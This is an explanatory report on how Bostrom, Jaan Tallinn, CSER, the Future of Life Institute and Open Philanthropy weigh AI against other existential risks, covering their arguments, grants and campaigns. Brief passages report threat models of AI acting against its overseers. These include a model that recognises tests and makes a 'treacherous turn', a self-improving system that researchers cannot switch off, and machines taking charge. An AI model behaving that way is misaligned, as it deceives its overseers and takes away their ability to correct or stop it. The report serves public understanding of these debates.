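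There is no sign that the faculty acted because it disagreed with the institute about the danger of AI. Within four months Oxford announced a new AI laboratory in the same faculty, with different staff. Dafoe's team had already left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, Drexler continued to work on AI governance, and Sandberg joined a new institute in Stockholm that studies the long-term future. Jan Leike, another former researcher, helped develop the method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, which companies now use in every major chatbot. He later moved to Anthropic.

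### What Bostrom thinks now

Bostrom's next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about a world in which superintelligence has gone well. Some readers took it as a sign that he had become more hopeful, but he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking and that he was addressing a part of the subject that had seemed less urgent ten years earlier.

His more recent work on timing seems more like a change. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises a paper in which he calculates that launching a superintelligence could lengthen the expected lives of people now alive even if it had as much as a 97% chance of killing everyone. They will all die within decades otherwise, while a successful superintelligence might cure ageing. For example, if a person could expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with a successful one, a 3% chance of success would give them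 42 years on average.

Bostrom argues that delaying the launch of AGI may make it safer, but the best delay in his models is usually months or a few years. A longer wait is worthwhile only if safety research is moving at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, a short wait secures most of the benefit, and if it is hardly moving, even a long wait gains almost nothing. He advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing before putting it fully to use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A late pause would let researchers study the actual machine, but that machine would also be better at recognising a test than earlier ones. In an interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom said that leading models were starting to become aware of their situation and capable of strategic thinking, both of which a treacherous turn requires.

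The calculation counts only people alive today. Suppose that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%. At the present death rate, about 7% of those people would die during the pause, so the share who lived to enjoy a good outcome would fall from 80% to 79%, and the pause would leave them worse off as a group. But if future generations also count, as they did in Bostrom's 2013 case for making existential risk a global priority, a gain of five percentage points in humanity's chance of surviving matters far more than a ten-year delay. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about the pause. Bostrom had noticed the conflict in 2002, when he wrote that even a smooth passage to a far better world would be an existential disaster for those now living if it took eighty years and they died first. He described the question of whether people now living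 should have such a special claim as a deep problem and did not try to solve it.

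## What persuaded Jaan Tallinn, and how does he order the risks?

Unlike Peter Thiel, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn has said plainly that AI is the greatest existential risk. In 2021 he put synthetic biology second and dangers nobody has thought of yet third. An argument about self-improving machines convinced him. Most of the money from the fund he supports now goes to work on AI. He also invested early in two companies that build AI, and has admitted some doubt about the second investment.

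### How a programmer checked the argument

By 2010 Tallinn had finished with Skype, which he thought would probably remain the most successful project of his life. He had read Yudkowsky's version of Good's argument about an intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. In 2018 he said that recursive self-improvement, the idea of machines improving themselves, had done most to convince him. He imagined a laboratory accident in which a system that learns how to learn suddenly becomes much better at it and the researchers can no longer turn it off.

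Tallinn met Yudkowsky and examined the arguments of the group he later called "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute". He checked their arguments as he would check code. A program runs only if its author has specified every step, so he asked whether a machine could in principle follow the reasoning, or whether a metaphor hid a missing step. If he found no bug, he gave the conclusion some probability.

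Looking for bugs in an argument is a good way to catch confusion but a poor way to confirm that the argument is sound. Programmers find many of their mistakes only when they run the program. Tallinn himself describes feeling sure that his code was right, running it, watching it fail, correcting it and watching it fail again. Nobody could test Yudkowsky's argument by running it. Reasoning without a bug can also start from a false assumption.

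By 2018 Tallinn had added a second scenario. Ordinary machine learning might produce systems at least as clever as people that did not understand how they themselves worked. Such systems could not suddenly redesign themselves in a laboratory, but humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet. He found this scenario messier and said he missed the days when there was one crisp idea of what might go wrong. However, it made his worry less dependent on an intelligence explosion.

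Tallinn's reputation helped to persuade others. The philosopher Huw Price, who later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with him, had heard the arguments many times, but wrote that he began to take them seriously because somebody known for practical work in software did. Price's reaction is understandable, although success with Skype is not much evidence about superintelligence. *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) described Tallinn as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat.

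### The order he gave in 2021

Tallinn explained his ranking in a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*. He first applied the effective altruists' three tests and said that AI ranked much higher than any other risk. He then ranked the dangers solely as existential risks, putting AI first, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns" third.

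Tallinn thinks AI is likely to go wrong because a machine that ignores human interests is probably easier to build than one that respects them. In his view humans are only just clever enough to build a superintelligence, since a much cleverer species would already have done it, and so they will probably build the easier kind. He also compares the use of AI to delegation. Companies and armies hand over decisions because their rivals do, until no human is left in the process. The machines then making the decisions would have no reason to keep the air breathable, and a temperature change of a hundred degrees would hardly affect them but would kill everyone.

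Tallinn put AI first partly because it could cause extinction within the next 10 or 50 years. He also called it the only "meta technology" on the list, because getting AI right can help with the other dangers, while making synthetic biology safe would still leave AI to deal with. This second reason is about where effort does the most good, so it could justify working on AI first even if an engineered pandemic were the likelier catastrophe. Tallinn said he would prioritise AI "for pragmatic reasons".

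Tallinn ranked synthetic biology second because people could deliberately design an organism to wipe out a species, whereas evolution does so only by accident. He had heard no strong argument that people could not make something far deadlier than anything in nature. The research was also already under way, and he thought it might even be moving faster than AI. Unlike artificial general intelligence, however, a virus cannot think or plan, which gives people a great advantage over it.

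In 2018 he had said that synthetic biology had always been in "a very close race" with AI, because it was cheaper and easier to use for destruction. In 2021 he said AI was "much higher", but he may not have changed his mind. The 2018 question was about urgency, while the 2021 remark referred to the three tests together. When he ranked existential risks alone, he gave their order but did not say how far apart the first two were.

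Tallinn leaves third place open for a danger not yet known. People have worried about AI and synthetic biology for less than a century, so he guesses that another danger of the same size may well appear within the next hundred years. It might be an invention or a philosophical discovery, such as a reason to think that we live in a simulation.

Tallinn leaves nuclear war out of his top three risks because he expects some people to survive it. He thinks it was an existential danger from the mid-1930s to the mid-1940s, when nobody knew whether the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that it would not, with a safety margin that Tallinn remembers as about three, but he added that they later miscalculated the power of a thermonuclear bomb. Today the main danger is a nuclear winter, and he thinks between a thousand and a few million people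 would plausibly live through it, enough to rebuild civilisation. For the probability he deferred to the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which he remembered as putting the existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 1% or less, though he wasn't sure of the figure. He still takes the prospect of nuclear war seriously, and expects the city of Tallinn, where he was speaking, to be high on the list of targets.

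Tallinn ranks nuclear war lower because he thinks people would recover from it, and climate change lower because it is slow. He thought climate change was "very plausibly an existential risk", but probably not within the next 50 years. Someone who cared equally about the next two centuries could agree with him about the climate and still rank it higher.

His confidence in the order also varies by risk. He judged the AI argument himself, but he said he knew much less about biology and would defer to experts, as he did to Ord on nuclear weapons. His ranking is therefore only partly independent of the opinions of the institutes he supports.

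### A shorter deadline and stronger measures

Tallinn still talks about AI more than any other danger, but he now describes it as much closer. In 2021 he measured the time humanity had left in computation rather than years, which helps to explain the change. People who trained AI systems had told him that more computing power kept giving better results, so every improvement in hardware brought the danger nearer. If the gains from more computing power had started to shrink, he would have concluded that the method lacked something fundamental and that there was still time.

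In 2021 Tallinn already wanted to gain more time, but he thought talking to engineers inside the companies was most productive. He later published a tougher list of priorities for his giving, which included legal liability for AI companies, labelling requirements, certificates for data centres, a committee with a veto and a worldwide off-switch. By 2025 the list was more than a year old, and he agreed with a critic that it badly needed an update. When a reader asked how he planned to spend his money given his timelines for the danger, Tallinn (2025) replied that they were "quite uncertain".

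Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026 that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years unless governments regulated it and kept it under human control (Webb, 2026, *Jaan Tallinn warns of extinction in the next few years*). He wants to pause the training of new models temporarily. Oslobođenje's *Suosnivač Skypea upozorava* (2026) reports that he fears AI might begin to develop its own abilities beyond human control, which is close to the argument that first persuaded him. He also thinks governments do not yet see the risks, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic yatırımcısı Tallinn*.

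Tallinn said this "could" happen in a few years, not that it probably would, and he gave no probability in these reports. His warning covered only AI, so it does not show whether he still ranks synthetic biology second.

### Where his money goes

Tallinn started by giving small sums to many groups whose people seemed clever and shared his aims. He gave more to those that lasted and did useful work. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects, and had decided to give faster. He explained, half joking, that the human economy might not survive human-level AI, so there was no point in being richest when money lost its value.

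Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, committed to a level of giving from 2020 to 2024. For 2024, he pledged 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $2,100, so his commitment came to $42 million. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported that he had funded $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software.

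About half of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds that he funds. The table adds up the rounds in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* (2025) and later notices. The sums are not his personal totals, because he also gives in other ways and the fund's method allows for more than one donor.

| Year | Fund's grant rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter only) | $2.0 million |
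| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million, including $9.6 million that Lightspeed Grants organised |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | $20–40 million planned |

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of the 2025 money was for AI. It assigns each of 89 recipients to one or two causes, based on their websites. Many recipients do several kinds of work, so the AI share could be anywhere from 82% to 89%. Biological risks received about 7%, and global catastrophic risks other than AI and biology received about half of 1%, including $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Its author did not count earlier years in the same detail, but has the impression that AI was already the largest cause then, with less than half the money, and that nuclear war and general preparedness had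 more than they do now.

Spending therefore follows the order of the top two risks in Tallinn's stated ranking. He once thought these two risks nearly equal, but the gap in spending is very large, possibly because AI groups sent in more good applications.

Eight recipients shared about a third of the total, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The last column shows how much of each sum depends on the recipient raising money from other donors.

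| Recipient | Field | Recommended | Of which conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI forecasts | $2.04 million | $0.50 million |
| AI Policy Institute | AI policy | $1.64 million | None |
| MIRI | AI policy and research | $1.61 million | $1.39 million |
| SecureDNA | Biological security | $1.50 million | None |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Online forum and meeting space | $1.31 million | $0.50 million |
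| Palisade Research | Dangerous AI abilities | $1.13 million | $0.93 million |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Technology policy | $1.02 million | $0.02 million |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems | AI safety research | $1.01 million | $0.99 million |

Tallinn introduced the conditional grants to push applicants to look for other donors, because competition for the fund's money had become "ridiculously contested".

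For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned separate rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The organisers wanted to support causes that their earlier rounds had neglected, and they cited compassion as well as survival, so the climate round does not mean that Tallinn now ranks climate change among his top three risks. The self-enhancement round is more relevant to his ranking, because its organisers hope that cleverer humans could keep pace with AI, and Tallinn said in 2021 that people needed a wider margin of ability before they built a superintelligence.

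### How the fund's recommenders divide the money

Tallinn does not choose most of the grants himself. The fund uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process", which works in these steps:

1. An organisation applies, and somebody whom Tallinn or an adviser trusts decides whether to give it a small early grant. Almost every application that reaches the main round has one.
2. A group of recommenders studies the applications. For each one, every recommender enters a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant gets larger.
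3. The recommenders compare their curves, argue and revise them. They do not have to agree.
4. Tallinn looks at the discussion and enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
5. A program hands out the money in small steps, of $1,000 in Tallinn's 2021 description. Each step goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, and then to the application which that recommender values most, given what everyone has already received.
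6. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender values each of the first hundred $1,000 steps for charity A at 10 points and each later step at 2, and values every step for charity B at 5. The program will give $100,000 of this recommender's money to A and the rest to B. If another recommender has already given A $100,000, all of this recommender's money goes to B.

The recommenders do not know how much money they will control, so they have to say what they would do with a small budget or a large one. Tallinn thinks this makes them honest, as does his ability to stop deferring to anyone who does the job badly. These checks do not protect him from a mistake that he and the recommenders share.

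The S-process can generously fund a project that only a few recommenders love, which a committee that needed a majority might reject. In 2025 there were twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three each on tracks for fairness and freedom. The freedom track was expected to direct $2–4 million but directed $14 million, including nearly all of MIRI's grant. The main track, whose members included MIRI's leaders Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, gave MIRI only $46,000. The fund's spending is thus a ranking by Tallinn and the twelve recommenders, and it might have been different with other recommenders.

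### The investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn invested in DeepMind before Google bought it and served as a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. He was also one of the first investors in Anthropic. By September 2026 he stood to make billions more from that company's expected public offering, according to *WSJ*, ERR News' summary of a Wall Street Journal profile.

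Tallinn gave the Future of Life Institute two reasons for such investments. The first was that a shareholder gets a hearing. He joked that he invested so he could hang around in the companies' kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, and said he had literally done so. The second was that he could bring worried researchers together with the people building the systems.

His other reason was that the companies would raise the money anyway, so he thought it mattered who invested. A venture capital firm invests for pension funds and other clients, who can sue if it gives up profit for the good of humanity. Tallinn invests his own money and is free to lose it, so he can support founders who decide to refuse a dangerous contract. More recently he has added that he spends the proceeds on AI safety. His giving grows with his wealth, and he thinks it is needed most if AI advances quickly, which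 is also when his shares should be worth most.

The last argument holds only if money can still buy safety when the shares pay off. Tallinn is not certain that it will. He wrote in 2025 that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on. In 2018 he had also given a good reason to be wary of companies that pursue both profit and the good of the world, which is that anyone trying to maximise both has to trade one against the other. He said he therefore gave almost entirely to non-profits.

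DeepMind's history shows a limit to the argument about friendly shareholders. Once Google owned the company, Tallinn had no shares he could use to support its founders against a profitable but dangerous plan. Anthropic's sale of shares would bring in many new owners, most of whom would presumably want a profit.

Critics object that investors like Tallinn speed up the danger by helping to start another competitor. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby describes how companies that began by promising greater caution each joined the race. DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then discussed OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough.

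Tallinn replies that Anthropic would have found the same money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He believes its founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part early on. His claim about the money is plausible, since several other groups that left OpenAI found venture capital, but it is less convincing for everything else an investor brings. When a man known for fearing AI invests in a company, engineers who share his fear take it as a sign that they can join, and Tallinn accepts that his investment may have helped Anthropic with its first recruits. If he and the people around him had all refused, Anthropic might have lost staff and goodwill that venture capital could not replace.

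Tallinn has said that he was always a small investor who tries not to accelerate the companies, although in 2021 he said some of his AI investments had been bigger. The halt to training that he now wants would probably reduce the value of his Anthropic shares, so greed does not explain his views well. But he admits he cannot be sure whether some of his efforts do more good than harm, and says the same question keeps coming up in the fund's debates.

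Before Tallinn invested in Anthropic, he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares. He hesitated because investing might look like an endorsement of the company, and another potential investor stayed out largely for that reason. It is not obvious to Tallinn that the world would be better if he had also refused, but he concedes that the difference may not be visible yet.

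## Do the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute put AI first?

Jaan Tallinn helped found both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014. Both started out concerned with several risks. CSER still studies several, and it does not appear to have ever published a ranking with AI at the top. The Future of Life Institute now campaigns almost entirely about AI, so in practice it puts AI first. However, its leaders seldom compare AI with other risks, and talk instead about how soon superintelligence may arrive and who would control it.

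### The taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, Tallinn told the philosopher Huw Price in a Copenhagen taxi that he considered himself as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, so taken literally, the remark implies a chance of roughly 20%. Price told the story in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), an essay for the New York Times, and added that Tallinn was not always so pessimistic.

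Price already knew Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but Tallinn's standing in software made him take it seriously. Philosophers hear many strange arguments that they cannot refute but do not act on, so meeting a practical man who did act on one was a sensible reason to reconsider it.

Tallinn's career was a weaker reason to believe that AI was dangerous. Soon afterwards Price met a Cambridge zoologist who feared deadly designer bacteria and found the danger from AI far-fetched. Tallinn, a software engineer, and the zoologist each feared a threat from his own field. The zoologist admitted that he was no expert on AI, but added that in many areas even experts do little better than chance. If that is true of forecasts about AI, Tallinn's career should have influenced Price less than it did.

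Price later made his own case. He argues that human intelligence evolved under tight constraints. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in a modest amount of food, and the human brain has hardly changed for thousands of years. Machines free of those constraints might do the same work faster and better, and Price sees no strong reason to be confident that people would then fare reasonably well.

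Some people reply that AI has a poor record, or that minds differ fundamentally from computers. Price answers that brains are physical, so anyone who understood how they work could in principle build something that works the same way. He also asks the sceptics where progress will stop. If they think a machine could match a fish but not an early mammal, he argues, they should be able to name what the mammal does that no machine could. Others say that computers will never write philosophy, but Price points out that an automated furniture factory, similar to Bostrom's paperclip machine, could be dangerous without being able to.

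He concluded that he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he thought there was cause for concern. He ended with Tallinn's comparison to a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely. Somebody could accept all of this and still think an engineered pandemic is more likely than an AI catastrophe, so the seat-belt argument justifies some work on AI but not putting AI ahead of other dangers.

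### Three founders with different worries

Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge and already knew Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and then master of Trinity College. Rees had been warning since the start of the century that, for the first time, one species could determine the planet's future. Price introduced the two men, and the three founded CSER in November 2012, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study of the centre's influence. They chose to concentrate on dangers that people create because they thought asteroids and volcanoes were better understood and probably less of a threat.

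Rees seems to have worried most about biological risks. Price wrote that biotechnology got the most attention in Rees's work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, told an interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that Rees was particularly worried about ever more powerful biological weapons. Neither colleague named AI when describing Rees's concerns, though neither ranked those concerns in full, and Rees may have written most about biotechnology simply because he had most to say about it.

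Of the three founders, Tallinn feared AI most, Rees apparently feared biology most, and Price thought AI deserved serious study but did not claim it was the greatest danger. An official ranking would have required at least one of them to compromise.

When the interviewer asked Ó hÉigeartaigh whether the risks kept him awake, he began with nuclear war, recalling false alarms in which people mistook a flock of geese for incoming missiles or loaded the wrong training tape into a computer. He then turned to climate change and the loss of species, and finally to biotechnology and AI. He did not say that he was listing them in order of importance, but he did explain why AI was a more distant worry. He said existing systems could not cause a global catastrophe, though those of 20 to 50 years later might, and hardly any expert he had spoken to expected true general intelligence in under 20 years.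 By that reasoning, AI would move up the list if the technology arrived sooner, so his answer reflects the forecasts of the time as much as any settled view of the danger.

### What CSER studies and who pays

The centre had a famous board of advisers, including Stephen Hawking, long before it had researchers. Its early private sponsors included a manager of a New York investment fund, and their money paid for workshops, publicity and applications for larger grants, according to a CSER funding update. One application, to the European Research Council, failed in the final round. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the centre was founded, and the full-time team later grew to fourteen, according to CSER's *About us*.

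The Templeton World Charity Foundation, built on the fortune of the investor John Templeton, paid for the programme that CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* describes. The programme's hypothesis was that researchers would learn more by studying these dangers together in one centre than separately. The foundation later financed a second programme, *A Science of Global Risk*, and a Cambridge trust gave a five-year grant. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, had given CSER a little over $200,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. That is about 1% of what the fund's rounds had handed out by the end of 2021.

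In early 2025 the site menu on CSER's *Events* page listed seven research programmes, one each on AI, biology, the environment, global justice, failures that spread through connected systems, extreme technology in general, and the methods of studying global risk. No programme was devoted to nuclear weapons, though the centre's staff organised lectures and panels about them.

CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, from early 2020, shows in more detail how the staff spent their time. They had published six peer-reviewed papers in four months. One was about AI, on whether researchers should publish work that others might misuse. Four others covered the ethics of human extinction, the decline of the Roman Empire, policy after disasters and ways of estimating catastrophic risks, and the sixth was a bibliography of the field. The centre was hiring one researcher to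 study forms of artificial general intelligence. Another newcomer had designed video games that teach people about volcanic eruptions, and a third was a molecular biologist who would work on public policy. Four months is a short period, but the work was too varied for an institute devoted to AI.

The centre's best-known work on AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report produced with the Future of Humanity Institute and others. In a case study, the university credits the report with persuading OpenAI to delay publishing some of its results in early 2019. It also credits a 2014 workshop at the Vatican, co-organised by the centre's chair, the economist Partha Dasgupta, with contributing to the Pope's encyclical on climate change the next year. Universities write such studies for the assessors who help decide their public funding, so both claims are probably generous,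 but Cambridge did present an environmental success alongside the one on AI.

These counts understate how much AI mattered to the people involved. In 2016 CSER launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years for research on AI, and Price went to lead it. Much of the AI work that CSER might have done therefore went to another centre in Cambridge. Since 2023 both centres have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre that also works on AI.

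### Why CSER has no league table

CSER's researchers have given several reasons to distrust rankings of existential risks. Their 2020 review of how people estimate the chance of existential disasters found no single best method. It also found that people in the field often repeated figures from badly executed versions of a method when better versions existed. Both findings are reasons to hesitate before ranking risks by those figures.

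CSER says in describing its global justice programme that inequality, corruption and discrimination help to cause many different risks. This supports Carla Cremer's objection to sorting risks into separate categories. A donor with one grant to make still has to choose among subjects, but a centre with fourteen researchers can assign some of them to each.

CSER's *Response to the 2024 Doomsday Clock announcement* (2024) discusses nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI in turn. The centre's researchers were responding after the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal on nuclear and other man-made dangers, set its symbolic clock that January. They noted the dispute over whether AI threatens humanity's survival, but thought it was doing nothing to improve the assessment of AI's risks. They agreed that links between AI and nuclear or biological weapons add significantly to the danger.

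The centre's current director, S.M. Amadae, took over in March 2025. She is a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to manage catastrophes, according to her staff profile, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. In 2026 she and her colleagues published a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports her view that a new nuclear arms race is beginning. She thinks AI makes nuclear war more likely, because a leader with 15 minutes to decide may defer to a system that favours rapid escalation. The centre also teaches a master's degree in global risk and was recruiting another assistant professor in 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*.

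### How the Future of Life Institute turned to AI

The Future of Life Institute opened with a public discussion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 on the benefits and risks of technology. The five panellists were Tallinn, the synthetic biologist George Church, the geneticist Ting Wu, an economist and a physicist. The institute's founders included the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who has worked as a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind.

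Nuclear weapons were a substantial part of the Future of Life Institute's early work. The institute coordinated scientists' support for the United Nations treaty that bans nuclear weapons. In 2017 it gave its first annual award to Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

But AI attracted the first large donation. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, which CSER helped organise, on how to make AI beneficial. Thousands of people signed an open letter that came out of the conference and called for research on safe AI. Elon Musk gave $10 million for a research programme, and the first round of grants gave about $7 million to 37 projects. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the first round if all of it came from that round.

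AI ranked first in the institute's grants from 2015. The institute's public identity changed later, and no single year marks the change. In 2021 its stated mission was still to steer transformative technology away from large-scale risks, and Cambridge's case study from that year describes a volunteer-run organisation that worked to reduce existential risk. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) called it "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank" in an announcement of their joint work. MIRI is fourteen years older, though the institute may be the largest.

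Between those two descriptions, in 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency that made its endowment worth about $666 million. This was more than 60 times Musk's donation and over four times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds gave away from 2019 to 2025. Part of Buterin's money paid for a $25 million grant programme. The institute had already been interested in AI for six years, so the gift cannot have caused that interest, but it allowed the institute to pursue it on a scale that no other group in the field could match without asking a donor first.

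### From a research agenda to a ban

The institute's three main open letters on AI asked for progressively more.

| Date | What the signatories wanted | Some of those who signed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, many AI researchers |
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, by government order if companies did not agree | Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak |
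| October 2025 | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |

The first request was easy to accept. Even the sceptic Yann LeCun signed the AI principles from the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The 2023 letter was much more divisive. Musk signed it but predicted that the leading developers would ignore it, and none of them paused.

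People also signed the 2023 letter for different reasons. Musk feared for humanity's survival, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was worried about propaganda and similar harms. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, so a signature does not show how someone ranked extinction by AI against other dangers, or even whether they believed in it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whose work the letter cited, objected that it took questionable ideas for granted and neglected the harm that AI was already doing. She was disputing which of AI's dangers came first, and a ranking that lists "AI" as a single risk does not address that question.

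The institute published a poll with the 2025 statement. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* that the public generally agreed with the call. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it as fast as possible. These figures support the campaign, but few people would object to requiring proof of safety for any technology, and respondents were not asked to rank AI against nuclear war.

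Aguirre explained the hurry by saying that superintelligence might be only a year or two away, and that once it existed "the machines are going to be in charge". The short timeline does not distinguish AI from nuclear war, which could also start within two years. The loss of control might, if people could recover from a nuclear war, as Tallinn expects, but not from a superintelligence taking charge. Aguirre was arguing for a ban, though, and did not compare the risks.

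On 9 February 2026 the institute took its case to voters by launching Protect What's Human, a campaign that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina and could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). That maximum is more than the institute's whole first round of research grants. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, described the campaign as an advertising blitz. In March the institute organised a declaration that demanded, among other things, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm and a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe. More than a million people had signed it by September.

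Nearly every headline in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 newsletters is about AI. Apart from an update on the Doomsday Clock, even items on war, cancer and the Pope's first encyclical appear because of their connection with AI. But much of this work has little to do with extinction. In its *Media room*, the institute announces a partnership with the state of Florida to protect families from AI, which includes training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. Such work may win allies for stricter laws, and it partly answers Mitchell's complaint. Because the institute's spending on AI includes this work, a ranking by spending would exaggerate how far existential risk drives its choices.

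### Why the two institutes diverged

Tallinn helped to found both institutes, so his opinion cannot explain the difference between them. The difference owes more to the other founders. Rees and Price, who co-founded CSER, were both influential and ranked the risks differently from Tallinn, while Tegmark and Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, came to lead a campaign against superintelligence.

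Funding had a similar effect. Templeton paid CSER to study extreme risks together, and Musk paid the Future of Life Institute to work on AI. Academic grants also usually tie a centre to the project that the referees approved, so a change of mind about the greatest danger may take years to affect the staff's work. Buterin's gift freed the Future of Life Institute from most of these constraints, so its leaders could act on their fears immediately, without first having to persuade anyone outside the institute.

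The Future of Life Institute gave CSER $1 million, which paid for a five-year post for the centre's director. According to *University of Cambridge*, the institute's summary of the grant, CSER could not have recruited Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023, without the money. Less than two years later the directorship passed to Amadae, a specialist in nuclear security. The grant did not turn CSER into an AI centre, even though the donor is preoccupied with AI. This is only weak evidence that a donor's priorities matter little, because the money was for a director and not for research on any particular risk.

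The kind of work an institute does probably affects its focus on AI at least as much as its funding does. A university centre benefits from covering many risks, because its staff build careers on what they already know and its students want a broad course. A campaign needs a single demand that a legislator can vote for, such as a ban on superintelligence. The two institutes could therefore come to differ in their focus on AI without either formally ranking the risks.

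The labels also make the two organisations look more different than they are. In their joint project, the Future of Life Institute and the Federation of American Scientists started from AI and asked how it affects other dangers, including biological attacks. Amadae starts from nuclear weapons and asks how AI makes them more dangerous. The same study of AI in nuclear command could count as nuclear research in Cambridge and as AI policy at the Future of Life Institute.

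## How did Open Philanthropy change its mind, and where does the money go now?

Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker in the field, took up AI later than Tallinn or the institutes. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, its future head, published a long argument against giving money to the Singularity Institute. In 2015 Open Philanthropy put biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks, ahead of AI, but in 2016 it made AI a major priority. Karnofsky had assumed that experts had strong arguments against worrying about AI, and he changed his mind mainly because he looked for those arguments and did not find them.

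### Early doubts

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven results. The same year, Karnofsky met several admirers of Yudkowsky, who told him about the danger from AI. He accepted that a very powerful AI was possible and that it need not share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the rest of the argument, and he took experts' lack of support as a sign that good counterarguments existed.

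By 2010 Karnofsky thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, according to a GiveWell blog post (2010). But he still did not consider the Singularity Institute a good use of a donor's money. The next year GiveWell (2011) recorded a conversation between Karnofsky, Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, and compared some of the institute's efforts to designing Facebook before people used the internet.

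### The objections of 2012

Donors kept asking GiveWell about the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend it and raised three main objections to its argument.

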